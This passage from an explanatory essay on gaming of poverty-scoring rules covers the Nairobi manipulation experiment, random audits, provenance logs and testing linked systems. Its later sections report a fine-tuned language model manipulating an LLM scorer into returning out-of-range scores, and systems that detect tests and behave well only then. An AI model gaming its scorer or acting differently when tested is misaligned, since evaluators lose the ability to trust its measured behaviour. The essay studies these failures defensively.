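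Each week the app offered every participant a "challenge". In control weeks the payment did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could observe natural behaviour. In the other weeks, the rewards for single behaviours were random in size, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few were deductions. Because chance determined who got which offer, the average change in behaviour measured the effect of the reward, and the researchers used the response formula to calculate a cost from that effect.

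Behaviours that depend on other people were much harder to fake than sending texts. The estimated cost was 6.04 for each different person who texted the participant, compared with 0.03 for a sent text. Summary measures such as the average length of a call hardly moved. Their estimated costs run into the millions, but these figures should not be taken literally, because they are per squared second instead of per squared text and the estimation method deliberately pushes costs upwards when the evidence of a response is weak. Good predictors were not necessarily hard to manipulate. For example, average battery level was among the best predictors of income and intelligence, and it was easy to manipulate.

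The final phase ran from November 2019 to January 2020. The app now offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic, the scoring rule (LASSO or robust) and whether to disclose the rule. Participants in the disclosed group saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how changes in phone use would affect their payment. The characteristics came from the earlier survey or from the first week of phone data, so participants could not change them during the challenge, and any response to the payment was gaming.

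For income, the LASSO rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and paid 0.07 cents for each text received and 0.63 cents for each call made. The robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent and ignored texts received. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, since these were slightly harder to manipulate, and paid 0.54 cents for each call.

The table pools all the characteristics. It gives the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid, with standard errors in brackets.

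| | LASSO rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour in control weeks | $3.66 (0.02) | $3.74 (0.02) |
| Secret rule in use | $3.78 (0.08) | $3.71 (0.07) |
| Disclosed rule in use | $4.64 (0.17) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosing the LASSO rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Björkegren and colleagues report that the disclosed robust rule had 9.3% more error than the secret LASSO rule (standard error 4.2 points), which is a useful comparison for an agency considering switching to the robust rule and disclosing it at the same time. The robust rule's own error rose by about 11% when it was disclosed.

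The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant in the pooled results (p = 0.021) but not for income alone (p = 0.495). The 2023 version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from disclosure at 17% and 6%, so the size of the effect has since changed, but the conclusion has not. An online appendix on the American Economic Association's website, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), has the same pooled errors as the 2025 version but slightly different standard errors.

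A check in the appendix complicates the result. It excludes participants who had earlier been paid to change the behaviours that their final rule used, since this might have affected how they responded. Without them, the disclosed robust rule still has a lower error than the disclosed LASSO rule ($4.11 against $4.68). But the secret LASSO rule has an error of $5.12, so disclosure did not make LASSO worse in this sample. The $5.12 is puzzling because it comes from 1,155 of the original 1,344 weekly observations, yet implies a larger total squared error than the full set had. This is probably because the table calculates errors for each week and rule before pooling them, which gives a few small groups a lot of weight. The advantage of the robust rule under disclosure therefore looks more secure than the 23% loss in performance from disclosing the LASSO rule.

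The researchers also chose characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, a criterion not in their pre-registered plan. They acknowledge that this may favour cases unusually sensitive to manipulation. Server problems made them discard a full week. The robust rules used preliminary cost estimates, but under their final model the median rule still achieved 90% of the possible improvement.

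The behavioural model ranked the rules well but overestimated the error of the standard ones. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rules, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that invite manipulation, and that approximate cost estimates may be good enough.

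Approximate costs can also be obtained from a survey, which is much cheaper than a field experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a simulation of the income rule, the survey-based costs still produced about 80% of the improvement achieved with the measured costs. They made almost no difference to the rule for intelligence. A poverty agency could reasonably start with such a survey and save a field experiment for the signals with the largest weights.

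### Secrecy with retraining, or disclosure

Many organisations keep their scoring rules secret and retrain them when accuracy falls. In Nairobi, secrecy made gaming less effective in the short run. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants did not know the rule, compared with 75.4% when they knew it. People trying to look like high earners tended to send more texts, which the rule penalised.

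The experiment was too short to show how long a rule would stay secret. Participants saw a new challenge every week, while the fraudster described earlier studied one lender for months. If someone works out a secret rule, its error can jump without warning. Based on the pooled results, a secret LASSO rule would have a lower average squared error than a disclosed robust one only if the chance of a leak is below about 38%.

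A robust rule kept secret does better than either. Its error is $3.71 while it stays secret and about $4.13 if it leaks, so accuracy alone does not favour disclosure. The main reason to disclose a rule is to let people understand and challenge the decisions made about them. Björkegren and colleagues point to European data-protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. A robust rule loses less accuracy when it is disclosed or leaked, so a designer can use one before deciding whether to disclose it.

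Retraining is a weaker safeguard than it seems. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated it with the costs measured in Nairobi, the retrained rule came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. The retrained rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than the original. Each round also needs new measurements of the true outcome. An agency that surveys consumption once a year would need about four years to reach the best point, and it could not easily tell when to stop.

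### When the response is an improvement

So far the designer has treated every response as a nuisance, but the designer may want responses to a signal that causes the true outcome. An exam, for example, can lead students to study and learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, among others, on limiting a rule to such signals.

A causal signal is not enough if there is an easier way to move it. Suppose an hour of study adds one mark to a written exam, while an hour spent memorising leaked answers adds two. Any reward for the written exam alone encourages memorising. The school then adds an oral exam, in which an hour of study adds one mark and memorised answers add none. If the written mark has weight w and the oral mark weight v, an hour of study earns w + v and an hour of memorising earns 2w. Students will study if v is larger than w, even though the written exam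 is as easy to cheat in as before.

In poverty scoring, the value of causal signals depends on who responds to them. They suit an allocator whose funders judge it by the scores. If the scorer counts sewing machines and ignores roofs, the allocator can lower measured poverty by giving people sewing machines, which raise their income. But the same rule gives households that want aid a reason to sell their machines, which lowers both their score and their consumption. Because the score and the true outcome move together, this is not gaming, but it is worse for the family than hiding a television. When households are the ones responding, signals that are hard to change and do not affect consumption, such as the age of the head of the household, are safer.

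A single score that both selects recipients and measures the programme's success will give either the allocator or the households a bad incentive, whichever signals it uses. The two sides may therefore need different scorers.

Limiting a scorer to causal signals can also make it less accurate, by an amount that depends on what the other signals contributed. In Nairobi, phone behaviour explained less than 3% of the variation in income or in the intelligence measure. Björkegren and colleagues attribute this to a small and fairly uniform sample observed for a short time. The intelligence measure was whether a person scored above the median on a test, worth either 0 or 1,000 shillings. Paying everyone 500 shillings would give an error of $5.00 without using any phone data. The LASSO rule was expected to have an error of $4.97 on natural behaviour, so a causal rule that ignored the phone would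 be almost as accurate.

Dropping a stronger signal loses more accuracy. The proxy means test behind Togo's phone score explained about 48% of the variation in consumption, so its typical error was about 72% as large as the error from giving every household the same estimate. If the causal signals alone explained a hypothetical 20%, the error would rise to 89%, or by about a quarter. The agency would accept that increase only if it expected manipulation of the other signals to do more harm.

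Selecting the signals that are hardest to move is a different restriction, because a signal can be hard to move without causing anything. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this restriction for income and intelligence. It made the rules harder to manipulate but sometimes less accurate, and in extreme cases LASSO selected none of the remaining signals. Their own estimator did better because it could keep an easily moved signal at a reduced weight, as in the earlier table.

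### From people to software

The Nairobi experiment measured how hard it was for people to change their activity on their own phones. The difficulty may be entirely different for a program. A person finds it harder to arrange an incoming call than to send a text, because someone else has to make the call. A program that can edit the phone log can change either count just as easily, so moving weight from texts to incoming calls does not protect against it.

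Underestimating how easily a program can move a signal can make a scoring rule much less accurate. In the table's example, suppose the cost of moving the easy signal falls from 1 to 0.01 because of software, but people still differ in how well they can use the software. The robust rule based on the old cost then has an extra error of about 2,020 instead of 0.85. With the correct cost, the estimator would reduce the weight on the easy signal from 0.67 to 0.03, and the extra error would be 1.92. The conclusion that approximate costs are good enough is based on how people behave, and it probably does not extend to a cost estimate this far off. If one program moved everybody's signals equally, however, correcting the intercept would still be enough.

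The estimator's assumption that each further step costs more than the last may also be wrong. It fitted the Nairobi participants fairly well, but one person in the prediction survey noticed that if the reward for each second of calling is higher than the price of the call, two friends can leave a line open all day. Every extra second is then profitable, so only the length of the day limits the response. A program that tries thousands of inputs is more likely to find such cases than a participant who has a week and a few sliders to adjust.

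An operator who finds a pattern by trying inputs can also spread the cost over many records. Suppose it takes $1,000 of trials to find a pattern that fools a scorer, and using the pattern on one record is worth $10. No single household would pay for the trials, but an operator with more than 100 records would profit, since using the pattern on each further record would cost almost nothing. The average cost of gaming a record therefore falls as the operator controls more records, and an experiment on separate individuals cannot measure this effect.

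An agency could still use this method to measure a program's costs. It could offer the program random rewards for moving different signals, as the researchers did with people, and train the scorer on the responses. The Nairobi study did not try this, so its results do not show whether it would work. The agency would also have to repeat the measurement often, because a program's cost can fall as soon as somebody writes a better search method, while a person's cost of sending a text changes when the phone company changes its tariffs.

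## Measures at the level of the whole pipeline

Besides changing the scoring rule, an agency can change who measures success, which data they use, how often anyone may query the scorer, and how engineers test the systems together. Only a few of these changes have experimental support.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct protection is to judge the allocator by what households actually consume, rather than by the score it acts on. The agency sends surveyors to a random sample of households to measure their consumption. An allocator that buys metal roofs then gains nothing unless the families consume more.

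Suppose surveyors visit 100 random households and find that 60 are poor. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the scorer puts the rate at 30%, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. With a true rate of 30%, a random sample of 100 would contain 60 or more poor households less than once in 100 million draws. The size of the district hardly matters, since 100 households reveal about as much about a million households as about 10,000.

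Detecting smaller distortions requires larger samples. A margin of error of 5 points requires about 370 households, and a margin of 2 points about 2,300. The agency can get a narrower margin from the same number of households by comparing each household's score with its survey result. If the scorer wrongly classes 5% of households as not poor and gets the rest right, the average difference in a sample of 100 has a margin of only about 4 points. Interviewing several households in each village saves on travel but widens the margin, because neighbours tend to be similarly poor. With ten households in each of ten villages and a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours, the margin for the poverty rate grows from 10 points to 13.

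A small audit is cheap by the standards of poverty programmes. A preliminary draft of *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) puts the median cost of a national consumption survey at $1.3 million. The cheapest survey it lists cost $245,784 for 5,016 households in Kyrgyzstan, or about $49 each. At that price 100 interviews would cost $4,900, although a small survey spends more per household on training and travel. Collecting the scorer's inputs from households nationwide costs about $31 million in the median country.

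The sample has to be random because surveyors who choose convenient villages will mostly measure poverty near roads. It also has to be unpredictable to the allocator. In a district with 6,000 poor households, lifting all of them over the poverty line at $500 each costs $3 million. An allocator that knew which 100 households the surveyors would visit could lift the 60 poor ones for $30,000 and report a poverty rate of zero. Volkswagen's engineers similarly exploited a predictable emissions test by writing software that detected the test and changed how the car ran until it ended (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, 2026).

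The agency can therefore draw the sample after the allocator has spent its money, and spread the interviews over the year so that nobody can time payments to arrive just before them. It can also check whether the sampled households received noticeably more aid than everyone else, which would suggest that the list had probably leaked.

Households can still distort an audit by giving false answers, as some television owners in Indonesia did in a survey that did not affect who received aid. Surveyors can reduce this by checking what they can see, and a second team can repeat some interviews, but neither team can directly check what a household ate last week.

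The sampling arithmetic is standard, and the Togo trial showed that a survey can detect benefits that phone-based scores miss. However, the claim that unpredictable audits would restrain an automated allocator is supported only by argument.

### Tracking the gap over time

A single audit cannot distinguish gaming from a scorer that was wrong from the start. Repeated audits, each with a fresh sample, show when the score and the survey began to diverge. In this invented series, the scores improve steadily but the audit results do not.

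| Year | Scored as poor | Poor in the audit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| 2 | 50% | 59% | 9 points |
| 3 | 41% | 61% | 20 points |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

If the scores cover everybody, only the audits have sampling error. With 100 households audited a year, the change in the gap between two audits has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the agency would have good evidence of a problem by year 3.

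That problem might not be gaming, because scorers also go out of date. *Moving targets* measured this with repeated surveys of the same households in six countries. For a programme that covers the poorest 30%, an up-to-date proxy means test had an error rate of 37.1%, which rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year without updates. Programmes typically wait five to eight years before updating. Old household data added about three times as much error as an old model.

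Those errors are about which households are poor and can cancel out in the overall rate, but errors caused by an economic shock do not. World Bank researchers explain on the bank's Data Blog that housing, possessions and education barely change when a shock makes people poorer, so a model that relies on them predicts no change in poverty. A more sophisticated algorithm does not help, because the information is missing from its inputs. After a drought, an audit might find far more poverty than the scorer predicts even though nobody has gamed anything.

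The agency can separate these causes by also auditing similar areas that the allocator does not serve. Drought and ageing affect both groups, but the allocator's purchases change signals only in the areas it serves. If the gap widens by 20 points in those areas and by 5 in the others, the programme probably accounts for about 15 points. This comparison needs larger samples because it combines the errors of four surveys. About 165 households per survey would reduce the margin of error to 15 points.

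The surveys must also measure consumption. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* notes that many newer household surveys leave it out, so nobody can calculate poverty from them directly. If an agency fills in the missing figures with a model's predictions, its audit may repeat the scorer's mistakes.

### Separate signals for allocation and evaluation

An agency may want a cheaper measure of progress between audits. It should avoid the signal that the allocator uses to choose households, partly because that signal can show progress even when the allocator does nothing.

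Suppose a score consists of a household's true position plus an error that varies just as much. The allocator picks households whose scores average 2 points below the mean. Half of that shortfall is error, so their true positions average 1 point below the mean. When the scorer measures them again the next year with fresh errors, their scores average 1 point below the mean, and they seem to have gained a point. A second signal with unrelated errors would put them an average of 1 point below the mean in both years.

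The second signal must still respond to consumption. Rambachan and colleagues point out that if a signal does not predict the outcome at all, the common method of comparing predictions gives a precise estimate of zero, whatever the programme achieved. If an evaluator chose such a signal because the allocator could not influence it, they would confidently report that the programme had failed.

Satellite images are one possible measure of poverty, and *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact* argues that they can sometimes replace in-person surveys because they are cheap and quick. But they show the conditions of a place rather than the poverty of individual households, and an allocator that can pay for buildings can change what appears in them. They are more useful for tracking progress between audits than for replacing audits.

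Rankings by local residents are another option, and they may stay accurate longer than a formula. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) found that in Burkina Faso, a proxy means test at first identified people with low consumption better than community rankings did. Both became less accurate, but the test declined faster, and the rankings were better after one year, partly because residents gave weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

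However, residents can favour their relatives, and an allocator judged by the rankings has a reason to win over the people who make them. Separation also fails if one company supplies both signals or one program can edit whole household records. The Burkina Faso result concerns ageing, so the case for separation as a defence against gaming still rests on reasoning alone.

### Records of where inputs came from

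An audit can show that the scores are wrong without showing where in the pipeline they went wrong. To find out, the agency needs a record of where each input came from and what each program did to it.

Small changes at each step can add up to a large error. For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which someone checking a single step could easily overlook. Newer models may well lose less.

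Hammond and colleagues suggest tamper-evident logs and lineage tracking, which follows a piece of data through every system that handles it. In a common type of log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. If a cleaning program changed 300 records from thatched roofs to metal ones, an auditor could identify the program and the date. Counting the records before and after each step would expose a program that drops poor households as "incomplete". Hammond and colleagues also mention ecosystem graphs, which map the datasets, models and products that depend on one another and could reveal the undeclared consumers described earlier.

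Logs preserve false entries as well as true ones, so they would have kept the false answers that Colombian clerks typed in exactly as entered. Logs also cost money to store and put privacy at risk, because they would hold details of every household's phone use and possessions. The rewriting experiment demonstrates the problem that logs address, but it did not test whether keeping them reduces gaming.

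### Limits on queries

A limit on queries slows down anyone trying to work out a secret scoring rule. At ten queries a month, the 798 queries needed to reveal a linear score with 797 signals would take more than six years. Returning only "poor" or "not poor" slows them further, because each answer then carries at most one bit of information, and learning 798 numbers to about one part in a thousand takes at least 7,980 bits.

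Someone with 80 accounts could still make the 798 trials in a month. An attacker who has copied the model using the methods Manheim cites can run any number of trials without sending another query.

The allocator is harder to limit because it needs a score for every household it might serve. The agency could give it one score per household per year and require a reason for any resubmission. That would stop it from repeatedly adjusting a record to change the score, but it would also delay families who need to correct a real mistake. The case for query limits rests on this kind of reasoning rather than a field test.

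### Random decisions

A lottery near the cut-off can remove the incentive to move just across it. In an earlier example, lowering a score by one point cost a household $10 and the aid was worth $50, so a cut-off of 40 gave households with scores of up to 45 a reason to lower them. If the chance of receiving aid instead falls evenly from 100% at a score of 35 to zero at 45, lowering a score by one point adds 10 percentage points to the chance. That is worth $5, which is less than the $10 it costs, so households no longer have a reason to lower their scores.

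The lottery also misdirects some aid. If scores are spread evenly, a quarter of the households between 35 and 40 miss out on aid meant for them, and a quarter of those between 40 and 45 receive aid not meant for them. If software cuts the cost of moving a score to $1 a point, the agency would have to extend the lottery over more than 50 points to deter gaming, which would make the score nearly useless.

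Random decisions also create a comparison group, as Togo's programme did when it paid some people later. Whoever runs the draw can cheat by repeating it until favoured households win. The agency can prevent this by announcing beforehand which future public event, such as a national lottery result, will supply the random numbers. Randomised programmes are a well-tested way to measure effects, but the deterrent effect has only been calculated, assuming that households know their costs.

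### Limits on optimisation

Designers can also restrain the system that chooses actions. Manheim discusses Taylor's idea of a quantilizer, which ranks the possible actions and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This limits the damage from a rare scoring error. With a 10% cutoff, even an action with a wrongly high score is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a completely random choice.

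An earlier section described 1,000 invented programmes, ten of which had 50 false points added to their measured effect. The table shows what happens if an allocator picks one of the 1,000.

| Picks from | Chance of a mismeasured programme | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest scores | 100% | 5.0 |
| The top 2% | 50% | 7.5 |
| The top 10% | 10% | 9.1 |
| The whole list | 1% | 5.0 |

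If all the scores were accurate, choosing from the top 10% would lose little here, because those programmes average 9.5 points and the best achieves 10. The loss would be much larger if one programme were far better than the rest. The protection also weakens when the choice is repeated. An allocator that chooses again every month has a 72% chance of picking at least one mismeasured programme within a year.

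A quantilizer also depends on a list of options that no one has manipulated. If a supplier adds 100 slightly different roof schemes with the same false points, the list grows to 1,100 programmes, and all of those in the top 10% are mismeasured.

Manheim's main reservation is that this kind of restraint can stop a system from exploiting others or over-optimising by accident, but does not protect it from being exploited. An allocator that chooses cautiously is less likely to exploit the scorer. But the agency that owns the scorer benefits only if the allocator's owner accepts the restriction, and an owner paid by results has little reason to. A trading firm whose program is a quantilizer can still lose money to spoofed orders. Restraining each system may not be enough either, because the combined effect of several mildly optimising systems can still be over-optimisation.

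The closest experimental evidence comes from the reward-model experiment on language models described earlier, where a penalty for moving too far from the original model helped no more than stopping training early. That penalty differs from the restriction a quantilizer imposes, so the case for quantilizers remains theoretical.

### Testing systems together

Engineers normally test each model separately, checking a data-cleaning program against correct records and a scorer against surveyed consumption. Both can pass these tests while the combination fails. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, makes the general point that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

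Engineers can test a pair of linked systems by changing the upstream one while holding the true outcome fixed. In an invented example, they take several hundred households for which surveyors have already measured consumption. Of these households, 60% are truly poor. The engineers run the same raw records through two versions of the cleaning program and feed both outputs to the scorer. Because the households are the same, any difference in the scores comes from the software.

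| Share scored as poor | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning program A | 60% | 61% |
| Cleaning program B | 59% | 44% |

A team that tested program B with scorer 1, and program A with scorer 2, would approve both B and scorer 2 and then launch them together, the one combination that fails. This could happen if program B rounds small numbers of calls up to one, and only scorer 2 treats a phone with no calls as a sign of poverty. Testing all 45 pairs of ten components takes time, but replaying stored records is far cheaper than new fieldwork.

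Two experiments in the Cooperative AI Foundation's report show that a model's behavior can depend on who or what scores its output. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating other models, then told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the instructions said that a language model would do the scoring, 4% of the reviews contained an attempt to manipulate the scorer, and some made it return 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. None contained one when the instructions said that people would do the scoring, so a test with human graders would have missed the fault.

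The other experiment, by Jones and co-workers, combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time. The experiment involved misuse by a person, not gaming of a score, but it is strong evidence that testing systems separately can miss what they do together. Both experiments used models that are now old. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that testing practice has not changed much, and finds only two multi-agent tests in the documents that developers publish about the safety of new models.

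Replayed records cannot show how an allocator will affect the world. To study this, Reid and colleagues recommend simulations in which the real systems act on an artificial environment over many rounds, since a system may behave differently once it has a history with the others. Engineers can then change one component at a time, or insert a single error and follow it. In their example of a factory's supply chain, one program misreads an order quantity, and the testers measure how much money the error wastes downstream and how long a human manager takes to trace it to its source. A poverty agency could similarly insert one wrong roof code and measure how much aid it redirects.

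Rare faults are easy to miss. A fault that appears in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300. Reid and colleagues therefore advise testers to provoke failures instead of only repeating ordinary runs. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, although choosing the factor is a matter of judgement. Testing then moves from simulation to an isolated copy of the real system, a small pilot and finally full use with monitoring. Pilot results can be misleading because staff usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the finished system.

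If a model judge reads the logs for signs of trouble, Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking it against human readers whenever any part of the pipeline changes. It also helps if the judge is built on a different model from the systems it checks, because similar models make similar mistakes, which also limits reward-model ensembles.

A system that recognises test records can behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so testers should mix test cases into ordinary batches. Getting organisations to cooperate is harder. Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls every system and leave out adversarial cases, so their methods suit an agency that runs its whole pipeline but not a pipeline shared by a hospital and an insurer. Hammond and colleagues note that commercial secrecy may stop developers from testing their systems together, and suggest that governments could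 arrange joint tests. The Gradient Institute's methods are guidance, and the report does not measure how many failures they prevent.

### Replacing a metric or learning from its decay

When people discover that somebody has gamed a metric, they usually replace it. Colombia did this with its scoring formula, and AI developers do it when they retire a benchmark that models have learned to pass. Gasser and colleagues accept that replacement is necessary but argue that it treats each failure as a local fault. They want oversight bodies to check continually whether their instruments still work, and to study why an instrument failed before choosing the next one.

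Suppose an audit of a poverty pipeline shows a 30-point gap, and the agency replaces its roof-based score with a phone-based one. The allocator can switch from giving away roofs to giving away airtime if its funding still depends on the score. If the agency had first checked which households accounted for the gap, it would have found that nearly all of them had new roofs from the allocator. It would then have seen that the problem was how it judged the allocator, and that another proxy would probably fail too.

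Gasser and colleagues compare this with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was about two microns out of shape. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were faulty and nobody had made an effective independent check. The error was consistent, which helped engineers trace its cause.

Their warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best performers, and gains on a metric without gains in the real-world outcome it is meant to track. They recommend using several evaluators with different incentives and giving each metric an expiry date, after which it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. Adding more checks brings more false alarms. If five independent checks each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 23% of the time. An expiry date can also interrupt a long series of poverty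 figures, so an agency should run the old and new measures side by side for a year.

The essay argues for these arrangements without testing them, and its claim that decay is inevitable seems too strong. Some phone signals in the Nairobi experiment hardly changed even when the app rewarded people for changing them, so they may stay useful for years. Also, an audit that measures consumption directly does not depend on how well a proxy tracks it.

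The essay's most practical example, from American regulation of medical devices, is a plan that sets out in advance how an AI-enabled device may change after launch and how the changes will be checked. A poverty agency could likewise commit to ending score-based funding if two audits in a row find a gap of more than 10 points. With samples of 100 and no real gap, chance alone would trigger this about once in 400 pairs of audits. A fixed rule would also make it harder for officials to ignore manipulation that helps them meet a target.
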